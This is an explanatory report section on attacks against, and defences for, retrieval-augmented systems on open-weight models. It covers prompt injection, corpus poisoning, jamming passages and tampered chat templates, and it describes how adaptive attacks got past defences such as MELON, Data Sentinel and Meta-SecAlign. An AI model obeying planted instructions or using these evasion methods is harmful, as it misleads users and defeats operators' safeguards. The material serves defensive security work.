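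### Should a defence assume that the attacker knows the model?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is short and easy to replace, while replacing a leaked design is slow and expensive. Zou and colleagues cite this principle to justify assuming that their attacker knows the retriever's parameters.

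If an operator relies on keeping the generator secret, an attacker only has to guess from a short list of popular open-weight models. Product documentation or other researchers may already have named the model. When Chaudhari and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's ChatRTX, they treated its retriever as unknown, but Zou and colleagues name the default one, which anyone can download.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks designed for each defence and a large computing budget. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences that rely on careful prompting, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with the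 fixed attacks to over 95% with the adaptive ones.

Public weights give an attacker both gradients and unlimited practice attempts, and the attempts look more valuable. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work on the text itself, such as having a second model propose changes and keeping those that score best. These methods need many attempts but no access to the model's parameters. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded on every scenario.

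These tests put the attacker's text directly into the model's input, without a retrieval step, so the rates cover only the last step of an attack on a RAG system.

The usual reply to Kerckhoffs's principle is that secrecy still makes attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues measured this effect for MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same actions both times, the instruction must have come from the document, and MELON flags it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, an attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker who knew the published method and its code succeeded 95% of the time, by writing instructions that the model follows only in the first run. Secrecy would therefore have stopped about one in five of the attacks that succeeded with that knowledge.

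Some defences rely on a secret, much as a cipher relies on its key. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret phrase to repeat while ignoring the document, and flags the document if the model fails to repeat it. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case they tried without needing the secret, using texts that redefined the task but still let the detector repeat the phrase. The phrase therefore gives less protection than a cipher's key, which an attacker normally has no practical way around.

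Keeping a defence's parameters private didn't help much either. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, which are separate models that screen inputs for attacks. Attacks got past Google's proprietary Model Armor and two published detectors more than 90% of the time. The most resistant detector, which attacks got past 71% of the time, was also published. However, the attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, and hiding those would make it harder to search for a successful attack.

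The benefit of secrecy depends on the attack. Hiding the generator's name would have cut the jamming rates from between 32% and 72% to below 20%, with almost no effort. Hiding the name does not help against a fluent false passage or a plain-English instruction, because neither depends on knowing the model. An attacker who can plant several documents could also prepare one for each likely generator.

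Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregard how much computing an attack needs, so they consider a defence insecure even if breaking it takes a day on a cluster of graphics cards. That is a sensible standard for researchers who claim to have solved the problem, but they also accept that imperfect detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A town library is more likely to face an attacker with a few hours than one with a cluster.

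## What falls to the operator who runs the model?

An organisation that rents a hosted model also gets the provider's staff and systems. *Silent Brothers*, a SentinelLABS report by researchers at the security company SentinelOne, describes how large providers employ security and fraud teams, limit how fast customers can send requests, run systems that detect abuse, and can close accounts. Downloaded weights come with none of this, so if the library runs Llama 3 on its own computer, it has to do these jobs itself or go without.

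| Duty | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering inputs and outputs | The provider filters by its own policy | The operator installs a filter or has none |
| Abuse monitoring | The provider watches traffic from all its customers | The operator sees only its own traffic, if it keeps records |
| Updates | The provider updates the model and the software that runs it | The operator updates the software and chooses when to change models |
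| Logging | The provider, and any reseller in between, may keep prompts | The operator decides what to keep and has to protect it |
| Access control | The provider checks a key, which the operator must keep secret | The operator has to add a login, because some popular software has none |
| Document store | The operator | The operator |

The last row is the same in both columns, so paying for a hosted model doesn't keep a false notice about Saturday hours out of the corpus.

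Hosting also has its own risks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on criminals who steal companies' keys and resell the AI access. In one case they made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

Logging is probably the greater worry for a hospital, because each request in a RAG system carries passages from the hospital's documents. In an experiment with nearly 2 million requests to AI services, the security researcher HD Moore planted unique test credentials and links in prompts, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica. Each secret went to one provider in one request, so he could tell where a leak had happened. He found signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers, where attackers reused hundreds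 of the test keys, and concluded that some resellers had logged prompts and passed them on. Moore advises organisations to run models on their own infrastructure where they can, and otherwise to buy directly from a major provider.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

When a provider finds a flaw in a hosted model, it can update the model on its own servers, and every customer gets the new version. Meta cannot alter or delete weights that people have downloaded to their own computers. Jaiswal and colleagues name the lack of central monitoring and quick patching as a threat specific to open models. SentinelLABS adds that people compress the weights, retrain them and build them into products that the developer never sees.

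These flaws are also hard to patch the way programmers patch software. Llama's tendency to follow instructions in documents comes from billions of parameters acting together, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer has to train the model further and publish new weights.

A new release helps only the operators who install it and retest the system around it. A company that fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new ones. The new release may also be worse in some respects, as Mistral 7B v0.3 was on harmful questions. Attackers still have the old weights and can keep practising against them for as long as anyone runs them.

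Old releases stay in use. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues searched the internet daily for a year for open servers running Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models. They saw the original Llama 3 on 360 of the 362 days with data, the last of them in February 2026, 19 months after Meta released version 3.1. Both Llama 3 and Mistral appeared under the label "latest", but this is only Ollama's default name, and a copy doesn't update until someone downloads the model again.

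One benefit of running the model is that an operator who has tested a release of Mistral 7B will still have exactly that model next year, whereas a hosted provider can change or retire a model at any time.

### What scans of open servers found

Ollama servers are easy to find because they normally answer on the same port and return a list of their installed models without requiring a login. Xu, Li and colleagues found 152,137 addresses over the year, about a quarter of which appeared on a single day, but only 16,059 on the last day. SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days, with about 23,000 of them producing most of the activity. Counts from a single scan are smaller. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives 12,269 servers without a login. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers on 10 November 2026, according to KIberblick's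 *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

These server counts don't form a trend, because each group counted differently. Cisco's researchers found 1,139 servers in September 2025 through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a post on the insecurestack blog, reports that the same query returned more than 25,000 in April 2026 and argues that better indexing could not explain all of the increase. Better indexing probably explains most of it, though. In the daily scans by Xu, Li and colleagues, the count never fell below its starting level of about 10,500, so the earlier query must have missed roughly nine servers in ten.

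Llama ranks first among model families in both year-long scans, with Qwen2 second. But the "llama" label, which covers 46% of the entries in *Ollama in the Wild*, seems to describe a model's architecture, not its developer. No Mistral family appears in the top ten, even though Mistral's default model alone has more entries than the seventh-placed family. Ollama probably files Mistral under "llama", and probably Vicuna too. The counts for individual models are more reliable. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 and Mistral each appeared in roughly 11–14% of the daily server records.

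Most of these servers lacked a login. In November 2024 the security company Trend Micro found over 3,000 open Ollama servers and only eight that required one. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that 2% of the 36,769 AI endpoints in a later scan had one. These scans somewhat overstate the proportion of servers without a login, since a well-protected server may not be recognisable as an AI server.

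Owners also seldom installed updates. Xu, Li and colleagues tracked servers whose version of Ollama predated the fix for one of five known flaws. Depending on the flaw, 0.4–2.9% had updated by the end of the year, while 30–65% had disappeared. The most common version over the year, 0.1.33, dates from 2024 and lacks the fix for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server.

Rapid7 found signs in the model lists that outsiders had already used 4,209 of its 7,675 servers, or 55%. Some lists contained models fetched from bare IP addresses. Others included GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, which nobody can download, so these were presumably small models under false names. An operator whose software requests a model by name could get an outsider's model instead. On 55 servers, the entries contained paths to files such as the system's password file, though Rapid7 had no proof that anyone had read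 them.

In the SentinelLABS data, 48% of hosts offered tool calling, which lets a model trigger other software. At least 201 hosts used standard "uncensored" prompts that tell the model to drop its refusals. An owner may well want that on a private machine, but on an open server anyone can use the uncensored model.

### What a scan cannot show

None of the Ollama scans can detect whether a server has a document store attached. SentinelLABS treats having both a chat model and an embedding model as a sign of RAG. Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of the open servers in its scan and suspects that many of them serve systems with internal documents. But people also use embedding models for ordinary search and sorting text, and a RAG system can get its embeddings from an outside service, so the true share of RAG servers could be higher or lower.

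Trend Micro found around 240 open servers running ChromaDB, a popular database for embedded passages, and more than 70 running a similar one called Weaviate. It tested its own installation and could read, change and delete the documents without a login. An attacker with that access could write a false passage straight into the corpus, without needing a Wikipedia edit or a well-ranked web page. They could also read the genuine passages first, which made false ones more effective in the experiments by Li and colleagues. These counts are two years old and much smaller than those for Ollama, but a single open database could hold a hospital's patient letters.

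Scans also miss servers behind a firewall, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of operators get this right. If the library puts its chat page on the web but keeps Ollama and the database on an internal network, scans won't find either one. That setup would stop the intruders Rapid7 saw, but the false notice about Saturday hours would still reach the model because it arrives through the normal route.

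### Model files and the software that runs them

Anyone can change open weights and upload the result. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited a single fact in GPT-J, an older open model, and put it on Hugging Face under a misspelling of the original developer's name. The altered model scored almost the same on a standard benchmark, so an operator who ran ordinary tests would have seen nothing wrong. An operator can guard against this by downloading the model from the developer's own account and comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one.

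GGUF, the file format that Ollama and llama.cpp use, stores the model's chat template along with its weights. The template adds the marker tokens around each turn. As *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains, the software loads this template automatically, and anyone can change it with ordinary file-editing tools without touching the weights. A tampered template can add an instruction to every conversation, and someone who inspects only the weights or the system prompt would miss the tampering.

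A flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a system for running AI agents, shows how this could happen after installation. On Windows, NemoClaw made the local Ollama server reachable without a login, and a malicious web page could reach it. According to *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026), the attacker could then rewrite the model's template, adding instructions that would persist through all later conversations, hidden from the agent software above the model. The security company that reported the flaw described a possible attack that it had not caught in progress.

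Serving software has also had serious traditional security flaws. In May 2026 researchers disclosed one in Ollama that let an outsider copy the contents of the server's memory. The leak could include access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026). In a RAG system it could presumably include retrieved passages too.

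Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 but did not present that release as a security update. The flaw then went months without a CVE number, the public identifier that scanning tools use to warn of outdated software, according to @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由* (2026). An operator who installed only the releases marked urgent would have stayed exposed.

Other parts of the system have similar problems:

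- **llama.cpp:** Researchers presented ten flaws at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, some of them critical errors in how the program handles memory, according to Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*.
- **vLLM:** This program serves models to many users at once. In 2025 its developers fixed a flaw, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, that let outsiders run code on the server. It affected only installations using an add-on called Mooncake.
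- **ChromaDB:** A flaw disclosed in May 2026 also allowed outsiders to run code on exposed servers, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity team.

These flaws do not depend on the model family, so an operator who replaces Llama with Mistral on the same unpatched server remains just as exposed. Unlike a flaw in the weights, each has a fix that the operator can install.

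### What developers and authorities ask

In the model card for Llama 3.1, the document that accompanies the weights, Meta wrote that its models are not meant to run in isolation and that it expects operators to add safeguards. It supplies some of these, including Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard, a small classifier that looks for planted instructions and jailbreaks. Its licence also binds users to an acceptable-use policy, but Meta cannot see what happens on private servers, so it has little means of enforcing the policy.

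Mistral AI wrote in the model card for its first model, Mistral 7B Instruct, that the model has no moderation mechanisms and that the company hoped to work with the community on guardrails. In late 2024 it introduced a moderation classifier as a hosted service, so an operator who chose Mistral to keep documents in-house would have to send text outside to use it. LMSYS released Vicuna's weights without a filter.

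Public guidance for operators covers language models in general rather than particular ones. The best-known checklist is the Top 10 for LLM applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. In the 2025 edition's entry on weaknesses in embeddings and vector databases, OWASP advises operators to enforce permissions inside the database, accept documents only from verified sources, and keep tamper-proof logs of what the system retrieves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, the comparable attack on databases. It advises them to limit what a system can do after a prompt injection succeeds.

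Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, checked their list of defences against those of OWASP and the American standards agency NIST. For retrieval they recommend lists of approved sources, labels that record where each passage came from, and checks for outdated documents. They also tell operators to assume that users can extract the system prompt, and to keep passwords and private data out of it.

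Checking permissions inside the database matters most for confidential documents. If a hospital's database checks a user's permissions before it searches, patient letters that the user isn't allowed to see never reach the model. Telling the model not to reveal the letters is less reliable. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama 3 a similar instruction, it copied out the retrieved passages almost as fully as before. The database check works the same way whether the generator is Llama 3, Vicuna or Mistral.

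When data-protection law requires operators in the European Union to report a breach of personal data, they generally have 72 hours from learning of it, according to KIberblick. An operator without logs may struggle to find out which documents leaked, or whether any did.

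## Do defences trained into the model work across families?

Running a downloaded model is more work for the operator, but it makes more defences possible. A customer of a hosted model can edit the prompt and filter inputs and outputs. An operator with the weights can also retrain the model, read its internal activations, and change how it combines the retrieved passages. These extra defences work inside one particular model, so an operator who moves from Llama 3 to Mistral may have to repeat some or all of the work.

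Four of the best-known retraining defences, StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO, share a lead author, Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and each builds on the one before. Independent tests therefore deserve extra weight.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates commands from data in a language model's input, as a well-built database application does. Front-end software puts the operator's instruction in one section and the documents in another. It marks the sections with new tokens that ordinary text never produces, and deletes any text in the documents that would become one of these tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the text on either side into another. A planted document can still contain an order, but it can't forge the start of an instruction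 section.

The model learns what the markers mean only through training. Chen and colleagues used ordinary instructions, documents and good answers, and left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example had a document, they added an instruction from another example to it and kept the answer to the original instruction as the target. About half of these altered documents also contained a fake answer and a fake section marker, as if the model had already finished its first task. They didn't need to write attacks by hand, because any harmless instruction in the wrong section could serve as one.

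The tests used Meta's original LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. Each of the 208 test inputs included a document with an instruction to print "Hacked!". The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, and its first row shows the result for the most successful handwritten attack in each column.

| Attack | Llama 7B, no defence | Llama 7B, StruQ | Mistral 7B, no defence | Mistral 7B, StruQ |
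|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten orders | 96 | 1 | 96 | 2 |
| Orders that a second model rewrites and retries | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Strings tuned with the model's gradients | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

On both the Llama and Mistral models, StruQ stopped handwritten injected instructions but failed against more than half of the gradient-tuned strings. It had little effect on usefulness. A judge model rated the Llama model's answers above a reference model's 67.2% of the time before the defence and 67.6% after it, while Mistral's figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

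### Teaching the model which answer to avoid

StruQ makes the right answer more probable. But a language model can produce so many different replies that this may hardly lower the probability of the one the attacker wants. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore shows the model both the right answer and the attacker's reply during training.

In their example, the instruction asks for a Python function for the given task, and the document says "Determine whether a number is prime." Someone has added the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" to the document. The reply to prefer is the Python function, and the reply to avoid is that dinosaurs are extinct. The training method is direct preference optimisation, which Meta also used on Llama 3. It minimises

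loss = −log *σ*(*β* [Δ(*y*₊) − Δ(*y*₋)]), where Δ(*y*) = log *π*(*y* | *x*) − log *π*₀(*y* | *x*)

*x* is the input with the planted question, *y*₊ is the reply to prefer and *y*₋ is the reply to avoid. *π* is the model being trained, and *π*₀ is a frozen copy from before training. Δ is the change in a reply's log probability since training began, *σ* maps any number to between 0 and 1, and *β* is 0.1. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training leaves the Python function as probable as before and lowers the log probability of the dinosaur reply by 100, the term inside *σ* is 10 and the loss is almost zero. The comparison with the frozen copy keeps the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

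Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign to five models: Llama 7B, and both the base and Instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Handwritten attacks then succeeded 0% of the time on all five. The strongest tuned attack succeeded against Mistral 7B Instruct 89% of the time with no defence, 27% with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rates were 97%, 45% and 8%. On Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the unwanted reply to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

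The training recipe carried over from one family to the other with the same examples, the same loss and most of the same settings, though the section markers and learning rate changed with the model. The training produces a small correction to the weights that works only on the model it was trained for. An operator who runs Vicuna would have to train a new correction and keep the exact prompt format used in training, since a different format can make the model worse in unpredictable ways.

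### The same defences inside a RAG system

The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign used inputs from a general instruction set, with no retriever or competing passages. Shafran and colleagues, who did not develop either defence, tested both in the RAG system they had used for their jamming attack. For 20 questions that the system answered before the attack, they planted either a plain instruction to refuse or a blocker document with a tuned string. The table gives the percentage of questions jammed when the planted document was designed to make the system reply that the information is insufficient.

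| Model | Planted text | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Plain order | 45 | 60 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain order | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | Plain order | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Llama 7B | Tuned blocker | 60 | 80 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tuned blocker | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | Tuned blocker | 35 | 50 | 5 |

Each question is worth five points, so small gaps are not evidence of a real difference. SecAlign's effect on plain orders is too large to be due to chance on Llama 3 and Mistral. The drop on Llama 7B is also large, from nine questions to one.

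Shafran and colleagues write that StruQ defeats planted instructions. Their figures support this for Llama 3 and Mistral but not for Llama 7B, where the number of jammed questions rose from 9 to 12. The rise could be chance, but there is no sign of protection. When the planted instruction asked for a refusal on safety grounds, the jamming rate on Llama 7B was 40% with and without StruQ. In StruQ's own tests, instructions to print "Hacked!" had almost never worked on the same model. A likely reason is that the system prompt already allows "I don't know" as a reply, so an instruction to give it stands out much less than an instruction to print a strange word.

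StruQ gave no protection against tuned blockers, and on Mistral it seems to have made them more effective. In 60 attempts across three kinds of refusal, successes rose from 18 to 35 on Mistral and stayed at 21 on Llama 3. The blockers contain no instructions, so training a model to ignore instructions in documents would not obviously stop them.

It is less clear why SecAlign reduced their success to between 5% and 20% on all three models. Shafran and colleagues warn that the training may lead a model to ignore legitimate instructions as well. If so, a SecAlign model might be less likely to follow the system prompt's rule about saying "I don't know". That would reduce jamming but could produce more wrong answers, and the test did not measure whether the answers were right.

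Neither group tested Vicuna. The closest evidence comes from Llama 7B, on which StruQ did worst in the RAG test, because LMSYS built the earlier Vicuna versions on the original LLaMA. SecAlign's developers advise starting from a model already well tuned to follow instructions, because such models resisted tuned attacks better. Vicuna had much less extensive tuning than Llama 3, so the defences will probably work somewhat less well on it.

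### What the training costs in usefulness

SecAlign did not seem to reduce performance on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the loss was severe on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and on harder tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* reports the comparison and describes a corrected version of the training. AgentDojo tests assistants that use tools such as email and files, and SEP tests whether a model processes a text without obeying instructions inside it. All figures in the table are percentages.

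| Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| SEP usefulness score | 62.1 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| SEP planted instructions obeyed | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| Gradient-tuned attacks that succeeded | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, wherever it came from. When a user asked the defended model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty message. Meta-SecAlign fixed this by placing about half of the planted instructions at the start of the document. It also replaced the sample answers in the training data, which an old OpenAI model had written, with answers from the model to be trained, so that training no longer pushed the model to imitate another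 model's style.

The high AgentDojo score needs careful interpretation because the defended model did much better than the original. It stopped skipping tool calls or repeating them, but the developers don't know why, and the gain did not appear on other models. On Llama 4 Scout and on Qwen models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, the AgentDojo score fell by one to two points, while obedience to planted instructions in SEP fell from 96–99% to 5–6%. The recipe therefore works on both Llama and Qwen. Its developers did not test it on Mistral or Vicuna, although SecAlign's results suggest that it would work on Mistral.

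When the developers asked the 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite sentences phrased as orders without carrying them out, it produced a correct paraphrase 78.9% of the time with the training and 19.8% without it. A hospital might need a similar ability from such a model, because hospital protocols are full of instructions to staff.

The protection depends on how the software lays out the input. The training teaches the model to distrust one section, so the operator's software has to put retrieved passages there and not in the user's turn. *Heads of Security* (2026) shows how much the layout can matter even when the software fills the sections correctly. Planted orders to call a tool succeeded against the released 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign 5% of the time in that study's layout and 0.5% in the developers' layout, which repeats the user's task at the end of the prompt. This reminder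 alone lowered the rate on the undefended model from 46% to 10%, so it may account for some of the protection in the 0.5% figure. The 5% and 0.5% results also come from tests with different cases and scoring.

Text can also move from the distrusted section to a trusted one. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested planted instructions triggered by something in a later turn of the conversation. None of the direct instructions worked on the 70-billion-parameter model, but some of the delayed ones did, because by then the text was part of the trusted conversation history.

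### Wrong answers close to the right one

The planted instructions in SecAlign's training have nothing to do with the user's question, like the dinosaurs in a programming task. An attacker who wants the library's assistant to give the wrong closing time needs an instruction that stays on the subject. Gong, Liu and Wang (2026) found in *LocalAlign* that such instructions get past Meta-SecAlign much more often than unrelated ones. They tested planted instructions on two sets of questions about documents, HotpotQA and Qasper, the latter with longer texts. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the most successful of several handwritten attacks.

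| Model | Defence | HotpotQA | Qasper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 74 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 44 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LocalAlign | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 22 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | Meta-SecAlign | 16 | 4 |
| Qwen3 4B | LocalAlign | 2 | 2 |

On SEP, the same Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B followed none of the planted instructions. That result alone would lead an operator to badly overestimate how well the defence protects a question-answering system. The choice of model also mattered as much as the training. On HotpotQA, undefended Qwen3 4B followed planted instructions half as often as Llama 3.1 8B with Meta-SecAlign.

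LocalAlign keeps the preference training but changes the replies the model learns to avoid. Suppose the instruction is to say whether a forecast is sunny or cloudy by answering true or false, and the right answer is "True". A typical Meta-SecAlign example might plant a multiplication problem, for which the reply to avoid is "98". LocalAlign has a model write a planted instruction whose answer is wrong but plausible, here "False", and gives more weight in training to the examples whose wrong answers are hardest to reject. LocalAlign did worst on HotpotQA, where attackers who imitated the section markers still succeeded 23% of the time on Llama. Gong and colleagues suspect that planted instructions are harder to separate from useful evidence when a question draws on several passages. Such questions are common in RAG systems.

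### Attackers who keep trying

Like most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, Meta-SecAlign fails against adaptive attacks. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that three such attacks on the Llama 3.1 8B version succeeded 85–95% of the time. Two used a language model to propose and refine up to 800 versions of each planted instruction, and the third trained a small attacker model by trial and error. A fixed list of attacks succeeded against the same model 1.8% of the time.

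Chen and colleagues blame two features of the training. First, the planted instructions are weak, so they replaced them with instructions that another model had refined over 240 tries against the model in training. Second, the loss compares the model with a frozen, undefended copy that also sees the planted instruction and would often obey it. SecPO instead compares the model with how the copy behaves when the planted instruction is absent, which is the behaviour the operator wants.

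With both changes, the three attacks succeeded 7–12% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, and the average score on six tests of usefulness didn't fall. Chen and colleagues also reused the examples they had produced by attacking Llama to train Qwen3.6 27B, without generating new attacks. Success rates fell from 90–94% under Meta-SecAlign to 2–13%. Attacks refined against one family can therefore make good training data for another, and the researchers have released the data. Reuse also takes much less computing. Producing the attacks and training Llama took 18 hours on 16 data-centre graphics cards, while training the much larger Qwen on the finished data took 7 hours on 8.

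Chen and colleagues tested neither Mistral nor Vicuna. Their main results also assume an attacker who can't see the weights, which suits a hosted model better than a downloaded one. They report some improvement against gradient-tuned attacks, but results from a defence's own developers a few weeks after publication are weak evidence of how it will hold up against attackers in a year, since SecAlign also looked close to unbreakable at first.

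All of this training concerns instructions, so it does not teach the model to reject false information in a passage, such as a notice with the wrong closing time for a library.

### Detectors that read activations

The operator can also leave the weights unchanged and monitor the activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers as it processes text. RevPRAG (Tan and colleagues, 2025) looks for unusual activation patterns that appear when the passages contain a poisoning attack. TaskTracker (Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect planted instructions, and uses the change in activations after the model reads outside text to judge whether it has drifted from the user's task.

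The detection method carries over to a new model, but the detector has to be retrained. Separately trained models store the same information in different places, and their layers often differ in width, so a classifier fitted to Llama's activations does not work on Mistral's. To retrain it, the operator collects examples of clean and attacked inputs, runs them through the new model and fits the classifier to the resulting activations. This will probably work on many models. A similar classifier trained by Yu, Xing and colleagues worked as well on Qwen 2.5 7B as on Llama 3.1 8B, which follows instructions less readily. The detector could therefore be useful even on a model that readily follows instructions, provided the software acts on the alarm before showing the answer.

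### Keeping the passages apart

In an ordinary language model, each token can draw on every token before it through a mechanism called attention, so earlier passages in a RAG prompt can affect how the model represents later ones. If a false notice says the 5 pm closing time is outdated, the model's internal representation of a genuine page after it may already be influenced by that claim.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland) blocks this route with a method called SDAG. It changes the attention mask, which sets the earlier tokens that each token can use. A token inside a passage can use the operator's instructions and the earlier part of the same passage, but not other passages. The question and the answer can still use everything before them. The model therefore processes each passage separately and compares passages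 only when it answers. A persuasive false passage can still sway the answer at that stage, so SDAG reduces the attack's success but does not eliminate it.

The same change to the attention mask works on any model of the standard design, without training or a threshold to set. Tests on Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The change lowered the attack success rate substantially compared with ordinary attention. When the attacker placed a single false passage in the prompt, it also did better than two existing defences. With several false passages, it did best when combined with a filter that removes suspicious ones.

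With the mask, the models answered fewer questions correctly when there was no attack, presumably because their developers had trained them to read passages together. A short round of fine-tuning restored their accuracy and even improved it. So the mask transfers to other models without training, but an operator who wants full accuracy has to fine-tune each one. Customers of a hosted model normally have no control over the mask.

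### Finding the passage behind an answer

Suppose a visitor complains that the assistant gave the wrong closing time, and the librarian wants to know which of five passages caused the error. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem using the attention weights, which record how much each token of the answer drew on each token of the passages.

AttnTrace averages only the highest attention weights in each passage, because only a few words matter, such as "9 pm", and the rest would dilute an average over the whole passage. Simple averaging also works poorly when several planted passages support the same answer, because the model's attention spreads over all of them and each one looks unimportant. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on many random subsets of the passages and averages the scores.

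On HotpotQA with planted instructions, 95% of the texts AttnTrace picked out were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious texts. An earlier method, TracLLM, scored 80% on both measures and took more than 100 seconds per case, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace. AttnTrace needs no fitted classifier, so it should carry over to any model whose attention weights the operator can read. For a closed generator, Wang and colleagues assume that the investigator can run an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B on the same passages and answer. Their method shows where an answer came from but not whether it is false, so someone has to notice the error first.

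Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to raise the alarm before the system answers. (This is a different group from the one behind SecAlign.) Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token *xᵢ* in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with a fixed phrase *y*, "Yes, the answer is:". The measure is the size of a gradient:

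influence(*xᵢ*) = ‖∇ log *P*(*y* | *x*)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to *xᵢ*

TRACE then looks for influential words that recur across several passages and checks each one with a second calculation of the same kind. If the same words keep appearing, it flags the passages as poisoned. These words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

TRACE has the widest coverage of the three families. It was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and small Gemma, Qwen and Phi models, with the same thresholds for all six. With sensitive thresholds, it caught more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all of the models. With balanced thresholds, it caught more than 80% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 13% of clean questions. With strict thresholds, it wrongly flagged about 8% of clean questions.

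At that false-alarm rate, if attacks affected 10 of every 1,000 questions, an operator would get about 9 correct alarms and 130 false ones. The false alarms also tend to fall on the questions the corpus answers best. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, TRACE raised an alarm 39% of the time. An operator who repeats true answers across the corpus as a protection would therefore get more TRACE alarms.

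The attack in these tests also inserted five false passages per question into a system that retrieved five. TRACE's thresholds require the same influential words in at least three or four passages, so a single false passage, as in the DenialRAG experiments, could not trigger detection by itself. Chen and colleagues present TRACE as a first screening step for coordinated attacks, and the evidence supports that use on all three families.

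## Do defences around the model work across families?

Retraining a model or fitting a detector to its activations must be repeated for each new model. An operator can instead leave the model unchanged and alter the question, the prompt, the choice of passages or the way the software combines several answers. Most of these defences need no access to the weights, so the same program could in principle still be used if the operator switched from Llama to Mistral.

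### How five of them work

Suppose the library's retriever returns five passages for the question about Saturday hours. Three genuine pages give 5 pm, one notice is about story time, and a planted notice gives 9 pm.

In query paraphrasing, a language model rewords the visitor's question before the search. A planted notice that opens with a copy of the original question then matches the search query less closely and may drop out of the top five results.

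The version of InstructRAG that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested adds instructions to the prompt telling the model to evaluate the passages critically. The model still processes all five passages together and selects which to use.

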